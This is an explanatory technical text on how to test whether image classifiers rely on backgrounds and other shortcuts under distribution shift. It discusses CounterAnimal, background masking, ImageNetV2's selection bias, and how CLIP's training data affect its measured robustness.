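A tester can check the condition more directly by adding models whose reliance on backgrounds is known. One could be trained on pictures with the objects removed, and another on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. If the background-only model does as well on the shifted test as on ordinary images, the test hardly penalises relying on backgrounds. If the model trained on random backgrounds overtakes a conventionally trained model on the shifted images, the test can probably distinguish models by how much they rely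 on backgrounds. Neither result shows how the test treats other shortcuts.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on part of it. If the model with higher ordinary accuracy scores 10 points higher on 70% of the shifted images and 10 points lower on the other 30%, its overall score is still 4 points higher. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted images, in which higher ordinary accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy. Such a search will tend to find some images with this pattern by chance, so a tester who repeats it should choose the images with one set of models and confirm the trend with another.

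#### What users meet

Ordinary benchmarks can still help people choose a classifier. A biologist who buys more camera traps will use the classifier at new locations much like those in iWildCam, and wants to know how often it will be right there. If the model that is more accurate at familiar cameras is usually more accurate at new ones, the biologist can use that to choose between models, whatever features they rely on. Stanford HAI itself describes it as ideal for machine learning when such models generalise well. A benchmark that reverses every background could lead the biologist to reject the classifier that would work better at the new locations.

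The reply shows that these benchmarks can measure performance under the changes they contain, but not that they can test whether a model is free of shortcuts. It also depends on later use resembling the benchmark. Doctors cannot assume this about the chest drains in the pneumothorax data, because the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without a drain. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for datasets from events that disrupted the usual correlations, such as a pandemic, which would show how a model performs under a real change rather than an invented one.

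To choose a classifier for a particular region, the tester should use a representative sample of that region's places and animals. But to claim that a classifier does not depend on the scenery, the tester needs images in which the scenery predicts the wrong answer, even if such images are rare in practice.

### Choosing baseline models and reporting results

The right baseline depends on what is being tested. To find out whether a new training method helps, the baseline should be models with the same training images and pretraining as the new model, but without the new method. To find out whether pretraining on ImageNet helps, the baseline should be models without it. The iWildCam models with and without pretraining follow different lines, so a pretrained network that uses a new method could be well above the line for models without pretraining and exactly on the line for pretrained models.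 Comparing it with the models without pretraining mixes the effects of the pretraining and the method.

The baseline models should also cover a range of ordinary accuracies on both sides of the model being judged. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* used 24 models with ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, and acknowledges that these are too few and too similar to establish a line with confidence. Training some networks on fewer images, or saving them at earlier stages, is an easy way to widen the range. But saved stages of the same network are not independent models, so a tester who computes a confidence interval for the line should resample whole training runs.

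A single line does not fit the results on some shifted test sets. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while accuracy climbs steeply among better models. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. A tester should therefore plot the points before trusting the formula, and connect those from each model's successive training stages so that trade-offs like those on Camelyon17 are visible.

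The tester should always report ordinary and shifted accuracy side by side, with the number of images used to measure each. Relative accuracy and the drop are convenient summaries when the models have nearly equal ordinary accuracy, since all the measures then rank them in the same order. When ordinary accuracies differ, the tester should add effective robustness, along with the equation of the line, the scatter around it and the list of baseline models. Relative robustness shows whether a remedy improved shifted accuracy.

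None of these figures replaces worst-group accuracy. In the example where every classifier labels half of the images by the ground, all of them fall on the baseline, so their effective robustness is zero. The best one recognises animals 95% of the time but still mislabels more than half of the cows on sand.

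## Finding out what caused a drop in accuracy

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the cows photographed on pasture and 70% of those photographed on beaches. The two sets of photographs probably differ in more than their backgrounds. People may photograph cows on beaches from further away, or at dusk, and either could lower accuracy even if the background had no effect. A tester has to rule out such causes before attributing the drop to the background.

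| Possible cause | How it can accompany an unusual setting | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Small or hidden animals | The photographer stands further back, or tall grass covers the legs | Draw a box around each animal and compare photographs with similar box sizes and visibility |
| Poorer photographs | Glare, dusk or a distant phone camera | Compare photographs with similar sharpness and brightness, ideally from the same camera |
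| Wrong labels | People misidentify an animal outside its usual habitat | Have experts relabel both sets without seeing the original labels |
| Harder individuals or poses | Young animals, birds in flight, unusual colouring | Record age and pose, and have people name the animals with the surroundings masked |
| Selection of images | Someone chose the settings or photographs using a model's errors | Choose on half of the photographs, measure on the other half, and test unrelated models |

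Labelling errors and differences in framing can each produce a sizeable gap in accuracy. If 2% of the labels are wrong in the usual setting and 8% in the unusual one, a classifier that names every animal correctly will score 98% and 92%. Framing can matter even more. Borji found that cropping ObjectNet's photographs recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist and removed those with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was largely hidden or small in the picture. They then labelled the background of each remaining photograph as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

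The finished set has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs in "easy" settings and 5,926 in "hard" ones. Wang and colleagues describe the easy settings as common for the animal and the hard ones as less common but still plausible. The table shows one CLIP model's percentage accuracy on five of the classes, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers.

| Animal | Common setting | Accuracy | Uncommon setting | Accuracy |
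|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.62 | grass | 70.91 |
| Black swan | water | 93.63 | earth | 68.87 |
| Flamingo | water | 79.70 | sky | 55.45 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.76 | tree | 41.84 |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.92 | hand | 17.02 |

Several of these pairs change more than the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded, and a beetle on a hand may be partly covered by fingers. The careful cleaning removed many heavily obscured animals and wrong labels, but it could not make the poses match.

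The dataset lists the polar bear under ImageNet's name, "ice bear", and CLIP compares each photograph with a phrase containing the class name. Part of CLIP's higher accuracy on photographs with snow could therefore come from the word "ice". A tester can check this by repeating the comparison with "polar bear" as the class name.

#### Backgrounds chosen with the help of CLIP's errors

Wang and colleagues used a model's accuracy, rather than a count of photographs, to decide which settings were common. They ran a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on the LAION-400M collection of web images, on every background of every animal. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy setting, and the one with the lowest became the hard setting.

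Comparing an animal's highest and lowest scores will show a gap even when the background has no effect. Suppose we have 100 photographs of an animal on each of six backgrounds, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the highest of six such scores exceeds the lowest by about 12 points on average, so nearly every animal would exceed the 5-point threshold.

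The model used for selection had a gap of 30.18 points across the finished dataset, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the selection would also pick out real differences in pose, distance or picture quality that happened to go with a background. Testing a second CLIP model does not remove these differences, because a photograph that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Splitting the photographs into halves, as with worst-group accuracy, would remove the part of the gap due to chance, but not the part due to real differences such as flamingos being in flight.

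#### What the selection does to comparisons with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues report that models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models. They intended their dataset to reflect CLIP's weaknesses, and they acknowledge that using CLIP to build it biases it towards CLIP. The dataset therefore provides good evidence that CLIP models share some weaknesses, but weak evidence that they rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. ImageNet-D has a similar problem, because it consists of pictures that several chosen models got wrong.

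Another difficulty is that the models differ in accuracy in the common settings, so the next table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that scored about the same there. The names in brackets are the sources of CLIP's training images.

| CLIP model | Common | Uncommon | ImageNet model | Common | Uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 72.94 | 48.74 | VGG-11 | 73.37 | 56.12 |
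| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.08 | 56.56 | VGG-11 | 73.37 | 56.12 |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 80.36 | 64.24 | ViT-B/32 | 79.84 | 64.36 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38 | 70.28 | ViT-B/16 | 84.97 | 74.98 |

CLIP's disadvantage in the uncommon settings ranges from zero to more than seven points. The model with the largest disadvantage in the table has the same design as the one used for selection. The selection model scored 67.13% in the common settings and 36.95% in the uncommon ones. A straight line between the two nearest ImageNet models, AlexNet and VGG-11, would predict about 48.5% in the uncommon settings, about 11.5 points higher than the selection model's actual score.

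Wang and colleagues also compared the models by effective robustness and report that their conclusions held. That calculation corrects for differences in accuracy, but not for the way they chose the photographs. A fairer comparison would include a second dataset, built by the same procedure but using an ImageNet model's errors to choose the backgrounds. If ImageNet models did worse on that dataset and CLIP models did worse on the first, the choice of model used to select the backgrounds would explain at least part of the original difference.

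Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence that CLIP's training method does not prevent reliance on backgrounds. They trained CLIP further on pictures in which each of nine classes had a particular background colour 80% of the time, then changed the colours in the test. CLIP's training method was no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named both the object and the background colour. Because the researchers chose the colours, the effect of background is mostly separate from differences in difficulty. The experiment does not show how much of the accuracy gap on photos of real animals comes from their backgrounds.

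### Removing the background from both sets

A tester can estimate how much the background contributed to the gap in accuracy by removing it from both sets of photographs. The gap should disappear if the background caused all of it, but much of it should remain if the animals in the uncommon settings are themselves harder to recognise.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OCCAM to remove the background from each photograph. A segmentation model produces a mask for each region of the photograph. For each region, OCCAM covers everything outside it with grey, crops the picture to a square around it and enlarges the crop to the original size. OCCAM then selects the region most likely to be the animal, and CLIP classifies the picture of that region.

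They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the mask as a channel alongside the three colour channels. The mask directs the network towards the animal, but the background pixels remain in the picture. Both models use the ViT-L/14 design. The table shows AlphaCLIP's percentage accuracy and the gap in percentage points for both models.

| | Whole photograph | Animal masked |
|---|---|---|
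| AlphaCLIP, common setting | 79.0 | 84.4 |
| AlphaCLIP, uncommon setting | 62.0 | 69.2 |
| AlphaCLIP, gap | 17.0 | 15.2 |
| CLIP with grey background, gap | 15.0 | 8.5 |

The first two rows form a two-by-two design, with the setting on one side and the treatment of the background on the other. The amount provisionally attributed to the background is

gap in whole photographs − gap in masked photographs.

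Covering the background cuts CLIP's accuracy gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points, a reduction of 6.5 points, or 43%. The remaining 8.5 points need another explanation. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in common settings may be about 8 to 10 points easier to classify.

AlphaCLIP's gap fell by only 1.8 points, but this is weaker evidence about backgrounds because AlphaCLIP can still use them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 96.0% with the grey background and 89.1% with AlphaCLIP using the same kind of mask.

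The small reduction may not even show that AlphaCLIP depended less on the setting. Masking raised its accuracy on both sets, and gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. On the logit scale, AlphaCLIP's gap was 0.84 before masking and 0.88 after. A tester should publish all four accuracies so that readers can check whether the result depends on the scale.

#### Choosing the mask with the true label

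The results in the table come from a version of OCCAM that uses the true label to choose the mask. It tries each region and keeps the one for which the classifier gives that label the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues use this version to study the effect of masking. It could not be used in practice, because a real user would not know the label.

Counting a classifier as right if it succeeds on any of several masked versions of a photograph can shrink the accuracy gap between common and uncommon settings, even if the classifier relies on backgrounds as much as before. Suppose it is right 80% of the time in common settings and 60% in uncommon ones. With two independent attempts at each photograph, its scores would rise to 96% and 84%, and the gap would fall from 20 points to 12. Different masks of the same photograph are not independent attempts, so the real effect should be smaller.

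Rubinstein and colleagues also chose masks without using the label, by finding the region for which five CLIP models' predictions were most certain on average. With these masks, CLIP's gap was 8.8 points, close to the 8.5 in the table. The version that used the label chose something other than the bird in only five of the 100 Waterbirds pictures checked. Using the label therefore seems to have had little effect on CLIP's result, although Waterbirds pictures are simpler than many wildlife photographs.

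#### Masking changes more than the background

The crop enlarges the animal, so it also removes size differences between the two sets. If animals were smaller in the uncommon settings, part of the 6.5 points comes from making them larger. A tester can separate the effects of size and background by first cropping and enlarging the photographs, then covering the background with grey as a separate step.

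Masking out the background can also leave too large a gap in accuracy between the two test sets. A poor mask may cut off the feet of a polar bear in long grass, while a bear on snow keeps a clean outline. The classifier would then do worse on the bear from the grass even if it had ignored the grass in the original picture. Masking both sets cancels only the damage they share, which is also the reasoning behind the same-class composites in ImageNet-9.

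This estimate depends heavily on the quality of the masks. With a different mask generator, FT-Dinosaur, CLIP's gap fell only to 12.7 points, so the background's contribution by the same calculation would be 2.3 points instead of 6.5. FT-Dinosaur's outlines fitted objects less well in other tests, and may have left more of the background in the picture. The 6.5 points are therefore an estimate for one classifier and one set of masks, and the true contribution could be larger or smaller.

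The effect of the background also varies between classifiers. For two other CLIP models, trained on more carefully filtered data, removing the background barely changed the gap, which was about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so background reliance is a poor explanation for most of their loss.

*SwordBench* (2026) still describes CounterAnimal's drop as showing that CLIP relies partly on the background. The masking result supports this claim for CLIP ViT-L/14, but it doesn't justify using the whole drop to measure that reliance. *SwordBench* uses only the photographs in uncommon settings as its test set. A low score on those photographs alone could come from any of the causes in the first table.

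### Looking at the errors themselves

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) estimates which part of each picture in CounterAnimal led CLIP to its answer. The method groups similar patches of the picture into clusters, then blocks the network's access to one cluster at a time. It rates each cluster's importance by how much blocking it weakens the match between the picture and the predicted label.

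One study compared the regions important to each prediction with a mask of the foreground objects, and classified each error as driven by the foreground or the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in uncommon ones. The background drove 6.23% of the errors in common settings and 7.26% in uncommon ones. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

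Multiplying these figures gives the share of all photographs with a background-driven error:

common: 32.1% × 6.23% ≈ 2.0%

uncommon: 46.6% × 7.26% ≈ 3.4%.

By this count, the background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the two error rates. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably measure how much a classifier depends on the background, which is consistent with the masking results.

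But this calculation probably underestimates the background's role, because a familiar background can prevent errors. Agarwal and colleagues describe a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the surrounding water. Suppose the bird's appearance favours another species by 2 to 1, while the water favours "water ouzel" by 10 to 1. Beside a stream, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "water ouzel", so the classifier gets it right. On a neutral background, it names the other species. The analysis would attribute this error to the foreground, as a confusion between similar birds, even though removing the water caused it.

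The masks also include other prominent objects in the foreground. If CLIP names a bucket next to an animal, the method counts this as a foreground error, although the bucket is part of the context. The masks are fairly accurate. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures, their average overlap with existing masks was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The meaning of the categories is more uncertain than the accuracy of the masks. Covering the background and measuring the change in accuracy gives better evidence of what caused the gap than sorting the remaining errors.

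#### A benchmark that changes one factor at a time

Agarwal and colleagues built a replacement called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects, and used an image editor to put each object in 20 settings, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 further versions of each, changing its size, viewpoint, position, rotation or orientation, for a total of 396,000.

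The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp images.

| Pictures | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds only | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| Also flipped left to right | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Also turned upside down | 48.3% | 15.2% |
| Also seen from a new viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| Also made smaller | 32.6% | 30.2% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller object each roughly halved accuracy, but only the smaller object greatly increased the share of errors driven by the background. This is plausible because a distant animal gives the network less information to outweigh the background, so object size and background are not entirely separate causes. If accuracy drops only for small animals, the classifier may be relying on the background when the animal is unclear.

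CLIP ViT-B/16 scored an average of 23.78 points lower on COVAR's pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs, but the editing itself could have caused part of the drop. A better baseline within COVAR would be the same object edited onto a usual background, such as a zebra on savanna.

Some of the other changes may also make the object too hard to recognize. To make an object smaller, Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around it by a factor of up to eight. If the new picture is eight times as wide, an animal that once filled a 224-pixel image is 28 pixels across, less than two of the 16-pixel patches used by ViT-B/16. People should try to name the objects in a sample of these pictures before a tester blames the classifier for its errors. A sample of the new viewpoints needs checking too, because they come from a program that guesses what the unseen sides of an object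 look like.

### ImageNetV2: a fall without a planned change

Accuracy can fall substantially on new photographs even when the people collecting them try to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that produced ImageNet's test images. They collected photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and had online workers check the labels. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

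Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. To analyse the fall, Recht and colleagues divided it into three parts. Let S and S′ be the original and new test sets, and let D and D′ be the wider sources from which they came. Writing A for a model's accuracy,

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

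The last part of the drop is sampling error, the chance variation in which new photographs were drawn. With 10,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point, which is too small to explain the drop.

The first part would be large if years of adjusting models to the original test set had produced scores that did not carry over to other images. Later models would then have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy following the line

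new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the original set came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, so a difference between the two sources of images was the most likely cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest photographs they had collected, so small differences in selection evidently had a large effect.

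#### How noisy matching made the new photographs harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult. They measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the labelled object, and chose new photographs so that these frequencies had a distribution similar to ImageNet's.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this matching. About ten workers judged each photograph, so its measured frequency was only an estimate. The unfiltered Flickr photographs included many poor examples, and some of them got high measured frequencies by luck. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check, so an ImageNet photograph probably had a higher true frequency than a Flickr photograph with the same measured frequency.

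They explain this with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, while the coins in the second are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. These coins have the same recorded flips as the first pile, but they are still fair, so only new flips will show the difference.

In a simplified model of the problem, the new set is a mixture of photographs like ImageNet's and photographs like the unfiltered pool. The share like ImageNet's is

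n / (n + α + β),

where n is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 71%, and 40 workers give 91%. More judgements reduce the problem but do not remove it.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected judgements from 40 workers for each photograph in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of ImageNet. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original measurements, ImageNetV2's average had been slightly higher, at 73% to ImageNet's 71%. The workers and conditions differed between the two studies, but Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the same bias in the original data. For example, repeating the matching with only five workers per photograph increased the fall in accuracy from about 12 points to 14.

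Finally, they estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's.

| Method | Remaining fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new judgements | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting, with a standard correction for noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

The last estimate is that the difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, with a margin of 1.5 points. This depends on the statistical model being roughly right, although all three corrections reduce the unexplained drop. The remaining 3.6 points could still include some selection bias, because two groups of workers, years apart, had approved ImageNet's photographs, while only the later group had approved the new ones.

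A tester who compares new photographs of cows on beaches with ImageNet's test images could therefore find a large drop in accuracy that the beaches did not cause. This is another reason to collect a control set of cows on pasture in the same way as the beach photographs. If the tester matches the two new sets for difficulty, different judges should measure the difficulty again after the tester has chosen the photographs.

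### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because their results affect the later ones.

1. **Relabel the photographs.** Experts label both sets without seeing the classifier's answers, and the tester removes photographs on which they cannot agree. Relabelling only the classifier's errors would be unfair, because some of its "correct" answers may also rest on wrong labels.

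2. **Measure people.** They name the animals both in the whole photographs and with the surroundings masked. BREEDS used a human baseline to check that its unseen subclasses were recognisable, and the same idea works for unusual settings. If people find the masked animals from the uncommon settings harder, the background cannot be the whole explanation. If they score nearly 100% on both sets, the tester can show the pictures briefly to make differences in difficulty easier to detect.

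3. **Match difficulty.** The tester compares photographs with similar animal size, visibility, pose and picture quality. Human scores used for matching should come from the masked pictures. Otherwise, if people also find a cow harder to recognise on a beach, matching on their scores may remove part of the background effect that the tester wants to measure.

4. **Remove the background.** The tester masks both sets in the same way and fills in all four cells of the two-by-two table. Repeating this with a second mask generator shows how much the result depends on the masks.

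5. **Swap the background.** The tester cuts out animals from both sets and pastes each one onto new scenes of both kinds. All the pictures then have cut edges, and each animal appears on both backgrounds.

The swap separates the effect of the background from the difficulty of the animal. Suppose a classifier gives these results for polar bears (the figures are invented):

| Where the bear was photographed | Pasted onto new snow | Pasted onto new grass |
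|---|---|---|
| On snow | 90% | 82% |
| On grass | 80% | 72% |

Changing the scene from snow to grass lowers accuracy by 8 points for both groups of bears. The bears photographed on grass score 10 points lower than the others on either scene, so something other than the background makes them harder to recognise. These differences add up to the 18-point gap between bears photographed and shown on snow and bears photographed and shown on grass. If the change to grass lowered accuracy by 4 points for one group and 15 for the other, the tester would have to report both figures, because no single number would describe the effect of the background.

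A tester who can retrain the classifier can also swap familiar and unfamiliar pairings of animal and background without editing any photographs. Zaazou and Thomas took pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trained classifiers on photographs that showed each animal on only one kind of background. Most of the test photographs reversed the pairing. A tester could train a second classifier on the reversed pairing and run both on the same held-out photographs. The pairing in each photograph would then be familiar to one classifier and unfamiliar to the other, while blur, pose and distance stayed the same. The sets for each pair of animals are small, and Zaazou and Thomas warn that results can depend heavily on how the photographs are split, so the tester should repeat the experiment with several splits.

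## Testing models trained on web-scale image collections

Swapping familiar and unfamiliar pairings works only if the tester chooses the photographs the classifier trains on. Many image models now come pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, and their users often cannot find out what those pictures show. Even a rare sight, such as a cow on a beach, may appear in the training data thousands of times.

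A test is contaminated when the model's training data contains images, contexts or subclasses that are meant to be new. Contamination comes in degrees because "unseen" can mean several things. If a test image shows a papillon, a small breed of dog, on a boat, the training data might include that exact image, other images of papillons, or images of other dogs on boats.

| What the training data lack | What they may still contain |
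|---|---|
| This photograph and near-copies of it | Other photographs from the same trip |
| Anything that looks very similar | Papillons on boats in another light or pose |
| Every papillon on a boat | Papillons on lawns, and terriers on boats |
| Every papillon, or every boat | Other dogs, or other vehicles |

A tester can usually check from ImageNet's labels whether a breed or background appeared in the training images, but a web collection has only captions, which may not mention the breed or a background such as a boat.

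### What CLIP does and how well it did

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking out an image's real caption from 32,768 pieces of text. Labelling an image by choosing among phrases such as "a photo of a dog" is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples, though the model may have seen dogs in training.

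In 2021, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. It also had a large lead on ObjectNet, and its accuracy dropped by only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half as much as that of most ImageNet models.

OpenAI argued that CLIP's scores are more realistic because the model is not trained on the benchmark's own data. To test this, its researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. This supports the view that some of what a network learns from ImageNet is useful only on ImageNet. However, CLIP could have learned from web pictures that resemble the shifted tests. It scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where people score 99.75%. OpenAI describes CLIP as generalising poorly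 to images that its training data do not cover.

### Captions or images?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible reasons for its high effective robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the training objective of matching images with text.

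To isolate the effect of the captions, researchers needed images that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they traced these back and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text contained the name of the class for 94% of the images. They trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels. On most shifted tests, the two kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy for a given accuracy on ImageNet, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

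The caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a small benefit from captions would have been hard to detect. A second experiment used about 15 million Flickr pictures, on which CLIP training does give higher effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone. They labeled 1.7 million of the pictures by searching the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, then trained the network further on those. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained on the full set of pictures and captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

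Changing the phrases used at test time and using other methods with a similar training objective also gave little or no extra robustness. The size of the training set does not seem to be the explanation either, because earlier work had found that training on a random part of a set lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the choice of training images. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use a varied collection without paying anyone to label it.

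This result has two possible explanations. The network may learn features from varied pictures that work in new settings, or the pictures may already include the settings used in the test.

### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation by retraining CLIP. They used the open collection LAION-400M because OpenAI's training set, which is about the same size, is private. Removing duplicates within LAION-400M left about 200 million images and hardly changed accuracy.

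They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the features that a CLIP network computes for each. For every test image t, they found the most similar ImageNet training image:

s(t) = max cos(f(t), f(x)), over all ImageNet training images x,

where f gives the features and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They then removed every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than s(t). If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a cat has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image above 0.6 goes. They also added ImageNet's training images to the LAION images, so that the closest remaining match was exactly as close as it is for a network trained on ImageNet.

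The table shows percentage accuracy before and after these removals. The last column is for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Images removed | CLIP before | CLIP after | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 377,340 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 77.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
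| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 27.6 |

Accuracy fell clearly only on the two sets of drawings and other artwork. Across the eight CLIP models, accuracy on ObjectNet ranged from 43.7% to 45.3%, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little. Removing the closest matches to all six test sets at once eliminated 12.4 million images, about 6% of the total, and left accuracy on sketches at 44.1%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

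Near-duplicates explain even less of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the sketches. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of these sketches and 35% of those least like anything in LAION. If its accuracy on the duplicated sketches dropped from 69% to 35%, its accuracy on the full set would fall by about 0.031 × 34 ≈ 1 point. Older benchmarks have the same problem. For example, 2.7% of ImageNet's test images have near-duplicates in its training set.

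The method depends on how well CLIP's features measure similarity. Similarities computed with a larger CLIP network correlated with the originals at 0.80 to 0.93, with the lowest correlation for ObjectNet. Both networks are versions of CLIP, so they may miss the same resemblances.

### Removing every drawing

The similarity filter removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a test sketch. Most sketches of cats and chairs stayed in the training data, and CLIP could have learned from them how sketches generally depict objects. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained CLIP only on photographs and tested it on renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and similar pictures).

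The researchers first had to separate photographs from renditions. One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures that kept fine texture generally counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the validation images accepted into each category belonged there. At these thresholds, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images. From about 200 million images, the researchers obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and left out the rest.

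The same classifiers showed that the earlier similarity filter had missed most of the clear renditions in the collection. Its largest removal took out only 24% of the 15.7 million, leaving about 12 million.

The researchers then trained CLIP on several sets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average percentage accuracy after they also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, such as photographs in a set of paintings.

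| Training images | Tests on photographs | Tests on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photographs. Since the number of training images stayed the same, this is strong evidence that CLIP's success with drawings comes largely from training on drawings. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio changed little between 4 million and 57 million training images. The researchers expect the ratio to hold for larger collections,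 which is plausible, but 57 million images is only a seventh of LAION-400M.

Photographs did help somewhat, since models that began with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The true benefit may be slightly smaller, because no filter removes every drawing. If 1% of the 57 million "photographs" were drawings, the model would have trained on 570,000 drawings.

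Mayilvahanan and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the 2023 study, but the two experiments removed different sets of images. Removing the nearest matches lowered accuracy on sketches by about a tenth, while removing all images in the same style more than halved accuracy on renditions. A tester who searches only for duplicates can therefore miss most of the contamination.

### From drawings to backgrounds and breeds

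On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the mixed collection, so its advantage on these sets does not depend on drawings. The 57 million photographs still include kitchens, beaches and bathroom floors, so the advantage may depend on having seen objects in many different places.

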